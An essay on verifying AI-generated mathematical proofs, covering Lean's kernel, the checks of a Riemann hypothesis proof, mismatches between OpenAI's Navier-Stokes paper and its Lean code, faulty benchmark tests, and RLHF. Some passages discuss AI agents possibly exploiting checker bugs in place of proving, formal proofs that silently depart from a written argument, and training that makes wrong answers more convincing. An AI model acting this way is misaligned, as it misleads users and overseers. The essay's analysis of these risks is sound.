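That is more than eight years of full-time work for one person, even with only one reader per result. OpenAI produced the average result with computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects to leaving researchers with the unpaid labour of checking so many unverified proofs. First Proof's organisers have tried to shift some of this burden to developers. In the third batch, a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank one received zero, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a doubtful solution.

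An unfamiliar style makes readers less reliable as well as slower. An expert in a familiar area can skim the routine parts and concentrate on where such arguments usually go wrong, but she can't do this with a manuscript that gives every step the same weight. If she then catches only half of the errors instead of nine in ten, the chance that a proof of 1,000 steps ends up correct falls from 90 to 61 percent. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof "is not written for humans". He thought it could help the field after some serious rewriting.

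People also write arguments that experts struggle to check. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki published a proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about how addition and multiplication are related. It was more than 500 pages long and used so many new definitions that nearly all mathematicians found it impenetrable. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* recounts that two mathematicians later translated large parts of it into familiar terms and found what one of them called an unfixable gap. Mochizuki replied that they hadn't understood his work. If the proof had been more readable, dozens of other specialists could have checked the disputed passage and settled the matter.

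In the same interview, the number theorist Andrew Granville says that the best way mathematicians have to verify a proof is for many people to look at it from different perspectives, which is close to what Hume thought. This requires many qualified readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If a leading specialist finds so few relevant papers in his own field, some of the others may never have more than one or two qualified readers. A mistake that those readers miss could go unnoticed for years, until someone tries to build on the result.

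A formal check can help experts decide which papers to read. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* dismisses the Yang-Mills manuscript as slop, but grants in the comments that a Lean proof of something new and important shows that the accompanying paper contains something worthwhile, so it may be worth reading. Experts would then read a long proof after a computer had checked it, mainly to learn why the result is true.

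## What a formal proof checker establishes

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof that nobody could read in full. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

### A two-line proof

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 5 belongs to the type of whole numbers and "Paris" to the type of text, so a computer can reject an attempt to multiply them before running the program. Lean also treats each mathematical statement as a type, whose members, called terms, are the proofs of that statement. Proving a statement therefore means constructing a term of that type, and a false statement is a type with no terms.

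This complete Lean theorem states that if two statements are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem swap` | Names the theorem |
| `(p q : Prop)` | Lets p and q be any two statements |
| `(h : p ∧ q)` | Assumes a proof, h, that p and q are both true |
| `: q ∧ p` | Gives the conclusion, that q and p are both true |
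| `:=` | Separates the statement from its proof |
| `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | Proves the conclusion |

In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair made up of a proof of p and a proof of q. The expressions `h.1` and `h.2` pick out the two members of the pair, and the angle brackets make a new pair. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, then works through the term:

1. By assumption, `h` has the type p ∧ q.
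2. By the rule for taking pairs apart, `h.2` has the type q and `h.1` has the type p.
3. By the rule for making pairs, `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` has the type q ∧ p.
4. This is the type that the theorem requires, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had forgotten to swap the two members and written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

The kernel checks the term without using the meaning of p and q. The term is a function that turns any proof of p ∧ q into a proof of q ∧ p, so a single check covers every pair of statements. A finite check can thus establish a claim about infinitely many cases, which testing trillions of zeros of the Riemann zeta function could not do.

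### Why trust can rest on the kernel

Few people write long proofs as raw terms. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how a large program called the elaborator expands the proof writer's shortcuts into full terms, which a small kernel then checks. If the writer or the elaborator makes a mistake, the worst result should be a term that the kernel rejects. So it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, an AI system or a guess, just as it didn't matter how the AI system had found the factors of 8051.

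This is most useful when nearly all attempts fail. People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. Suppose that one claimed proof in 1,000 is correct, so the odds start at 1 to 999. Approval from the expert in the earlier calculations multiplies them by 9, which still leaves them below 1 to 100. For an approval to raise them to 99 to 1, *s*/*f* would have to be:

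99 × 999 = 98,901

Even an evaluator who approved every correct proof could then approve at most about one wrong proof in 100,000. A human reader has no hope of meeting that standard, but a kernel plausibly could, because an ordinary mistake gets through only if it triggers a bug in the kernel. A rejection is much less informative, since the kernel also rejects a proof whose idea is right but whose formal version has a small gap.

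Hales announced his formal proof project for the Kepler conjecture in January 2003 and completed it in August 2014. Unlike the referees' work, the formal check covered every step, including the computer calculations. The project took about 20 work-years, and the proof runs to about 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

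Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using a proof checker to check an AI model's work is not circular, because the model works statistically and the checker follows its rules exactly.

The rules could also be inconsistent. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that loose rules for forming sets lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians responded with stricter axioms for sets and, separately, with type theory, on which Lean builds. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's. The paper also translates a version of that type theory into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets. Anyone who trusts this slightly stronger set theory therefore has little reason to worry that the basic logic of a proof assistant is inconsistent.

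### Placeholders, added axioms and bugs

A Lean file can compile without proving anything. An author who hasn't finished part of a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will issue a warning but treat the statement as proved so that work on the rest can continue. For example, a file that states the Riemann hypothesis with `sorry` as its entire proof would compile. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a single `sorry` causes Lean to accept everything that depends on it.

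An author can also assume a statement by declaring it an axiom. Some axioms are normal. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, uses three: that statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose a member of any non-empty type without saying how, and that equivalent objects become equal when they are grouped together. But if an author added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, Lean would accept a proof of the hypothesis that only cited that axiom. The command `#print axioms` reveals both tricks by listing every assumption a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, including any `sorry`.

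A bug in the kernel is harder to detect. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry` but exploited a kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", which has no valid proof and from which every statement follows. The developers released a fix within an hour of his report, according to their own account, quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

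The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers on the same proof, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that this worked well for years, but that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. This would undermine the estimate above, because a deliberate search might find a bug that an ordinary mistake would rarely trigger. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent do this unless someone had asked it to. Still, the discoveries led him to write con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. That proof assumes set theory is consistent, and someone has to check it too, so con-leche reduces what people have to trust but doesn't eliminate it.

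### The Riemann proof

The proof Alpöge released on November 20 has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of these files contain the whole claim. They state the theorems and derive them from results in the others. The theorems cover the original hypothesis and a generalised version for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe, for example, how often primes end in 7.

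Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. The post gives four questions to ask about any claim that Lean has checked an AI-generated proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria the day after Alpöge's release.

*Is the statement right?* Alpöge used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, so he could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the definition in a journal more than a year earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and it excludes the point 1, where the function goes to infinity.

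Dozens of people reported that the code compiled. Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

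An author could give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to an easier claim somewhere in the proof's 17 million lines of code. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file stating the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

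*Is the proof valid?* Sutherland's log shows that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Several checkers had already accepted the proof by the evening of its release:

| Checker | Notable feature | Result on November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Official checker, run on one file at a time | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written independently in the language Rust | Accepted the full proof in 28 minutes |
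| lean4lean | Subject of a long-running project to prove it correct | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche | Comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false statement | Accepted the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one construction in it. The full-proof checks used an exported copy with no runnable code, so malicious instructions hidden in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with the checks.

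### Unfinished checks and a shorter proof

The joint statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But Maier reports that the kernel had not finished checking the full export by the next morning. The kernel stage of Comparator, one of the two tools for matching statements, had not finished either, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run. menow.fr found some full checks still in progress in Sutherland's log that afternoon. The statement may refer to the completed file-by-file check, or somebody else's run may have finished sooner. The checks needed a more careful description, but the discrepancy gives little reason to doubt the theorem, since other kernels had accepted the whole proof and none had rejected it.

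Later work made these unfinished runs less important. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, completed a second full set of checks on November 21 (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a proof of exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, along with a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. The next day, after a five-hour run, Comparator confirmed that the 76,000-line version proved the right statements, and all six kernels it used accepted the proof, including the two official ones that had been so slow with the original.

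The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, instead requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In December the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

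### Whether a computer proof is an experiment

The people who checked the Riemann proof recorded running times, compared files and repeated one another's runs, as scientists repeat experiments. Philosophers were arguing about whether results checked this way count as mathematical knowledge long before Lean existed.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They needed a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, far too many to check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed the idea of proof. Mathematicians could follow earlier proofs from beginning to end, but belief in the four-colour theorem also depended on a machine having run its program correctly, which is a fact about the physical world. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem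 is not known purely a priori (independently of experience) and that mathematical knowledge is now partly empirical.

He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary genius on Mars. Simon first wins other mathematicians' trust with proofs they can check, and later announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check. They accept these results on his word. Anyone who believed the Riemann hypothesis because Claude has a good record in mathematics would be in a similar position. A kernel gives better grounds for belief, because people can inspect its rules and write a second kernel to test it.

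Tyler Burge defended the opposite view in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguished what makes it possible to know something from what justifies believing it. A student needs eyesight to read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but what she sees is not her justification for believing the theorem. Burge held that people are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it, and that a computer can pass on the results of reasoning as such a source does. A person could therefore know a theorem a priori by relying on a computer, even without following the proof.

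The kernel bug of July 2026 makes Burge's position harder to apply to Lean. The bug gave people a reason for doubt, which they removed by observing whether separately written programs gave the same result. Burge could say that these observations only removed the doubt and did not become part of the justification. But it is hard to say what else justifies the belief of someone who would have withheld judgement without them. Tymoczko's account therefore seems to fit the Riemann proof better.

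The contrast with ordinary proofs is smaller than Tymoczko suggested. A mathematician on page 90 of a proof relies on her fallible memory of having checked page 3, so she may have surveyed every line and still be less reliable than the kernel. Tymoczko's example, the four-colour theorem, also now has a formal proof, so people can accept the theorem without trusting Appel and Haken's original programs.

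### Certainty without understanding

A stronger complaint is that certification leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and imparting understanding. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* calls the declaration something of a consensus among mathematicians. Lean supplies only the certainty, and it can't determine whether a theorem is interesting. It can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University notes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

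Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so many of them cared more about the new ideas a proof might contain. Understanding AI reports that the proof is too long, broad and rough to tell yet whether it contains new ideas that are useful elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard was harsher about Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, saying we learn nothing about mathematics from it. But people already had a proof of that theorem to learn from, while the Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof.

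Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the versions now proved no longer depend on an open conjecture, even without an explanation of why the method works. But a mathematician who wants to extend the method to families of *L*-functions that the new theorems don't cover has to know why it works and where it might fail.

Formalising a proof can also help people understand it. Fields Medallist Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he still had some doubts about it. According to slides by Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

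Similar work has begun on the Riemann proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one central inequality, and how that inequality follows from thirteen other claims. It doesn't yet prove any of the thirteen in full, so readers can follow the overall argument but have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part. Mathematicians are still working through another proof of the hypothesis, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Even if it is correct, certifying it may take far longer than certifying Alpöge's.

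### Who can be certain of the result

Someone with a powerful computer can check the Riemann proof herself. Sutherland has published the files and commands, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes under four minutes on a machine that can run 64 tasks at once. She must still read the formal statement or trust the experts who have read it. Her certainty then depends on the kernel's rules and on the software and hardware working properly, not on her opinion of Claude or Alpöge.

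Everyone else has to rely on reports that such checks succeeded, and these reports are not fully independent. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model found the proof. There is no sign that this affected the results, but a sceptic would do better to run the commands herself, without Claude Code.

Alpöge's own certainty has much the same basis. He knows more about the argument than almost anyone, but he too has to rely on the checkers for the mathematics he hasn't mastered.

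## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement in the file. Someone therefore has to judge whether that statement is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the original claim in ordinary language.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose an AI system has to translate "There are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean, but it writes "prime" instead of "odd" and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because every step follows. The file contains no `sorry` or extra axioms. Running six more kernels would not reveal the mistake either, since they would all check the same statement about primes.

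No check by fixed rules can confirm that the Lean code matches the English sentence. The computer would first need the English translated into a form it could compare with the code, and that translation would itself need checking. A language model can compare the two directly, but it may be wrong, so its verdict has an *s* and an *f* like any other evaluator's.

In this example, the mistake changes the theorem, but a translation can also keep the theorem and change its proof. Anyone who relies on a theorem needs to know that its formal statement matches the intended one. A reader who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse parts of it also needs to know whether the computer checked that proof or a different one.

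### Proving a different theorem

The Navier-Stokes problem shows how much can depend on the exact statement. The official problem has four accepted alternatives, and The Rundown AI points out that two of them allow a smooth external force. OpenAI claims to have settled one of those two, using a fluid that starts at rest and that such a force sets moving. Someone who heard only that the equations can break down might imagine a fluid that nothing is pushing. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a breakdown without an external force, Hindustan Times reports. A headline could call either result a solution to Navier-Stokes, but the formal statement would show whether a force is included.

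People had to examine the formal statement in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to make sure it meant the same thing as the hypothesis. If it hadn't, the proof would not have settled the hypothesis, even if every step was correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could only be wrong if all the programs that checked it had unnoticed bugs, but this is true only of the steps.

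Meta ran into this problem with a project it announced in the spring of 2026. It said an AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote people in the Lean community who looked at the results. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalised 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

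Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful. The comments come from a few readers and cover only parts of the library, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. But they show that code can pass both Lean and a panel of AI judges and still contain mistakes that experts find quickly.

### A wrong proof with a valid certificate

To show how a proof can change in translation, Bastounis and colleagues used a theorem from school algebra:

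If x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0.

The theorem is true, but they gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that both factors are at least 0 when x is at least −1, so their product is too. Substituting x = 0 exposes the mistake:

original expression: 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

claimed factorisation: (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² = −1

The two results should be equal, so the factorisation is wrong. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative when x = 0.

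The researchers asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It did, but used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem follows. The user has a wrong written proof and a valid formal proof of the same theorem, and could easily believe that the formal proof confirms the written one.

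This happens because models usually take the written proof as a guide and revise the Lean code until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the code still follows the original reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the model can get Lean to accept the code only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a successful check says nothing about the written proof. That is slightly too strong, since the check does rule out one way for the written proof to be wrong, which is that the theorem is false. Take the unread proof of 1,000 steps from the earlier calculation. It had a 37 percent chance of being sound, and its theorem had a 68.5 percent chance of being true. Suppose a model can find a Lean proof of any true theorem. Once Lean accepts one, the theorem is practically certain, but the chance that the written proof is sound rises only to:

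0.37 / 0.685 ≈ 0.54

So a reader who has seen the formal check succeed should still be only slightly more than 50% confident that the written proof is correct. In the algebra example, she can try x = 0, which shows that the written proof is wrong regardless of what Lean has accepted.

### Two versions of the Navier-Stokes proof

OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes result both as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version after the company's agents had found the solution. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two versions and describe two differences.

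One is an estimate in a part of the proof that solves an equation whose input is a function called *F*. The estimate limits how large the solution's derivatives can be, given the derivatives of *F*. (A first derivative measures how fast a quantity changes, a second derivative measures how fast that rate changes, and so on.) To control the solution's derivatives up to order *m*, the paper's version requires the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4, but the Lean version requires them up to order *m* + 5. For example, controlling the solution's second derivatives requires six derivatives of *F* in the paper and seven in the Lean code.

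Both estimates can be correct. Both proofs break *F* into waves and show that the sum of the waves' contributions is finite. Solving the equation uses up one of the extra derivatives, which leaves three in the paper and four in the Lean code. In two dimensions, any number above two is enough to make the sum finite. The Lean estimate therefore assumes more derivatives than necessary, which makes it weaker. This need not matter for the main theorem, because *F* is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order. But Lean has not checked the paper's stronger estimate, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to check the paper's proof herself.

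The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, in the part of the proof that shows two solutions of the same problem must be identical.

| Pressure bound | Paper | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| What it depends on | The size of the difference between the two solutions | That size, and how sharply the difference varies from place to place |
| When it holds | At almost all times | At all times |
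| How the proof handles the hardest operation | Cites a published theorem | Uses a different argument that needs only a simpler fact |

The Lean bound covers every moment instead of almost every moment, so it isn't simply a weaker version of the paper's. The model seems to have proved its bound a different way, perhaps because it had no Lean version of the published theorem to cite.

Finding such differences takes a lot of work. The team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. AI-written code may make the comparison harder than necessary. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, analysed 96 projects from OpenAI's library and found that intermediate claims made 40 percent of the proofs longer, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib. A reader looking for the Lean counterpart of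 a particular lemma has to search through all of these claims.

An AI critic can help with this. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it took just over three minutes in each case to describe the mismatch and name the page of the paper and the Lean theorem involved. A specialist can then check the description against both. But the researchers had already chosen the passages, so these two examples don't show how many mismatches the model would find in 166 pages, or how many false ones it would report.

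Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that the code can't establish that the paper is correct, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that its proof is wrong. They also think that OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, very probably contains similar mismatches, but they have not examined it carefully.

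Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch. According to Hindustan Times, the company said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, only the proof in code has been checked, not the one in prose, and both are hard to read.

People also change proofs when they formalise them. Johan Commelin's team simplified the proof of Peter Scholze's theorem while formalising it, and the result is no less respected for that. But the team was working with Scholze, who learned from the changes, while OpenAI's readers had to find the differences themselves. A list of the places where the code departs from the paper would have saved them much of that work.

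OpenAI could also have translated the finished Lean proof back into English and published the translation. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check the new translation, which is no easier. That is a good reason not to treat the translation as certified, but it might still give readers a better starting point than a paper that follows a different argument.

### Harder than the halting problem

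Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can be relied on to translate every mathematical text faithfully. They start by imagining a textbook whose author has a long list of equations, each containing a whole number *n* (0, 1, 2 and so on) and several unknowns. She picks one equation and defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which it has no whole-number solution. She then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

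The remark is true of any number *r*, but the number the author describes may not exist. If the equation is x + y = n, for example, every *n* has the solution x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without one. In that case she has not defined anything, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate her remark.

But Lean accepts a translation anyway. By convention, Mathlib gives 0 as the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers. So *n* is 0 and *r* is 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. The convention is documented and convenient for people who know about it, but here it hides the fact that the original text makes no sense.

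To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator would need to know whether the smallest *n* exists. For a single value of *n*, a computer can search for a solution, but the search will never end if there isn't one. Deciding whether a program will ever stop is called the halting problem, and no general method can solve it. Suppose we had a magic box that could solve it for ordinary programs. We could use the box to find out whether the equation has a solution for each *n*, but we would still have to try *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on until we found a value without one. That search might never end either, and we couldn't use the box to find out whether it will, because a search that uses the box isn't an ordinary program.

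That is roughly why the problem is harder than the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove this for equations with at least nine unknowns besides *n*. They also construct versions with more and more layers of searching, and each version is harder than the last. When they call faithful translation harder than "any computational problem", they mean any problem with a fixed, finite number of layers.

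The theorem applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. It doesn't apply to one that may say "I can't tell" or, arguably, to one that adds "if there is such an *n*, then" before the author's remark. One can object that this condition changes the author's meaning, since she wrote as if *n* existed. But many mathematicians would probably translate the passage this way, and they wouldn't need a magic box to do it. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer human translators to AI systems, since nobody has shown that people can solve these problems.

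We also can't infer from a worst-case result how often the hard cases occur. Programmers are often sure that a particular program will stop, even though the halting problem has no general solution. Similarly, textbooks usually prove that an object exists before using it, or the reason it exists is obvious. The theorem rules out software that always answers and guarantees a faithful translation of every possible text, but it is compatible with software that is right 99.9 percent of the time on the texts people actually write. The complaints about Meta's textbooks are better evidence than the theorem on whether AI systems come close to that, because they were about ordinary textbook mathematics.

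### Programs, machines and tests

Programmers can use a proof assistant to prove that a program does what its specification requires. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that such a proof is about a model of the program and can't guarantee what a real machine will do when running it.

A program can find the midpoint of two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. It is easy to prove that the result lies between them. But many programs store whole numbers in a 32-bit format that can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 2,000,000,000, the sum on most machines wraps round to −294,967,296, and the program reports a midpoint of −147,483,648. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to ideal whole numbers, which have no upper limit, rather than the 32-bit numbers the program uses.

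A more careful programmer would include the 32-bit limit in her model and find the error. Fetzer argues that some gap would remain even then. People can prove things about an abstract machine because they define how it behaves. A physical computer's chips can overheat and its memory can fail. The claim that it behaves like the model is empirical, so people can test it but not prove it.

Fetzer is right about this, but his objection to proofs about programs is weaker than it may seem. An engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge can't prove that the steel is sound, but it is still worth doing. A proof that a program matches its specification rules out many errors that tests could miss. How much the gap matters also depends on the subject. A theorem about prime numbers is about the numbers themselves, so there is no physical object that could fail to match it. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes theorem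 is about equations, so it doesn't imply that real water can reach an infinite speed.

Most programs come with tests instead of proofs, and tests can also fail to match what people want. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, taken from real software projects, that AI companies use to compare their models. A solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent) had tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a problem might require a warning when a file is missing, while its test accepts only one wording, which the problem description never mentions.

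The audited problems were not typical, because a faulty test is one reason models fail. But even if the 362 unaudited problems all have perfect tests, the 82 with faulty tests make up 16 percent of the whole set. Programmers had screened the set before its release, and their review was not enough to make all the tests faithful.

Running these tests is a formal check, but the result can still be wrong about whether the program does what people asked for. In the odd-number example, an unfaithful statement let through a proof of the wrong claim. Here, unfaithful tests rejected good programs, which lowers *s*.

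### What is left for people to read

Some illustrative figures show where the risk lies once a formal check has succeeded. Suppose that a proof checker wrongly accepts one proof in a million, and that people misread 2 percent of formal statements and take them to mean something they don't. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that an accepted proof fails to establish the intended claim is:

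1 − 0.999999 × 0.98 ≈ 0.020001

The table shows what better checkers or better readers would achieve.

| Checker's error rate | Share of statements misread | Failures per million accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2% | 20,001 |
| None | 2% | 20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10,001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 2,001 |

In a million cases, a perfect checker would prevent one failure, while a second reader who caught nine misreadings in ten would prevent about 18,000. Someone with a spare hour would therefore do better to check the statement, unless she has reason to think the proof exploits a bug.

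The 2 percent is invented, and real rates must vary enormously. The rate is probably far lower for the Riemann hypothesis, where experts had vetted the definition long before the proof appeared. For the textbook McCarthy looked at, it would be close to 100 percent for anyone who assumed that the formal statements matched the book.

Even a rate of 2 percent compares well with reading the whole proof. By the earlier arithmetic, a proof of 10,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of being free of mistakes after an author and a good second reader have gone through it. With a formal check, they only have to read the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. The theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 takes one line in Lean:

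```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1
```

Someone who remembers school algebra can compare this formal statement with the English version once she knows that ℝ stands for the real numbers. She doesn't need to read the proof below it, however long it is.

Most important theorems are harder to read, because their statements use definitions that rest on other definitions. The Riemann hypothesis is also short in Lean, but a reader has to know what Mathlib means by the zeta function. Mathlib's definition is easier to trust because many people share it. If it were wrong, people who used it to prove well-known facts would probably have got stuck and noticed. An author's own definition, written for a single proof, has not been tested this way. However, Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could undermine every result that builds on it.

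Reading a formal statement instead of the work it describes saves much effort only if the statement is much shorter. A complete specification of a hospital's booking system, with its rules for urgent cases, cancellations and shared equipment, might be nearly as long as the program, and the staff who know the rules may not be able to read it. Nobody knows how to write a formal statement of the claim that the shadow in the patient's lung is harmless.

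## Oversight of AI work that has no formal check

Many of the questions people ask AI systems have answers that no formal check can show to be right or wrong. A minister asks whether a rent cap would reduce homelessness, an editor asks whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and an AI company asks whether its next model is safe to release. Experts who read the same answer may disagree about it, but someone still has to approve or reject it.

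### When approval becomes the target

AI companies also use people's approval to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The company then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the share that an evaluator approves is:

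ps + (1 − p)f

Training can raise this share by making more answers right, which raises *p*, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises *f*. The table gives an illustrative example of each.

| | p | s | f | Answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 65% | 69% |
| More answers are right | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 75% | 84% |
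| Wrong answers are more convincing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 75% | 60% |

Approval ratings can rise because an AI gives more right answers or because its wrong answers become more convincing. A company that looked only at approval would see the same improvement either way, although approval becomes better evidence that an answer is right in the first case and worse evidence in the second. If right answers are hard to find, making wrong ones convincing may well be the easier way to get a high rating.

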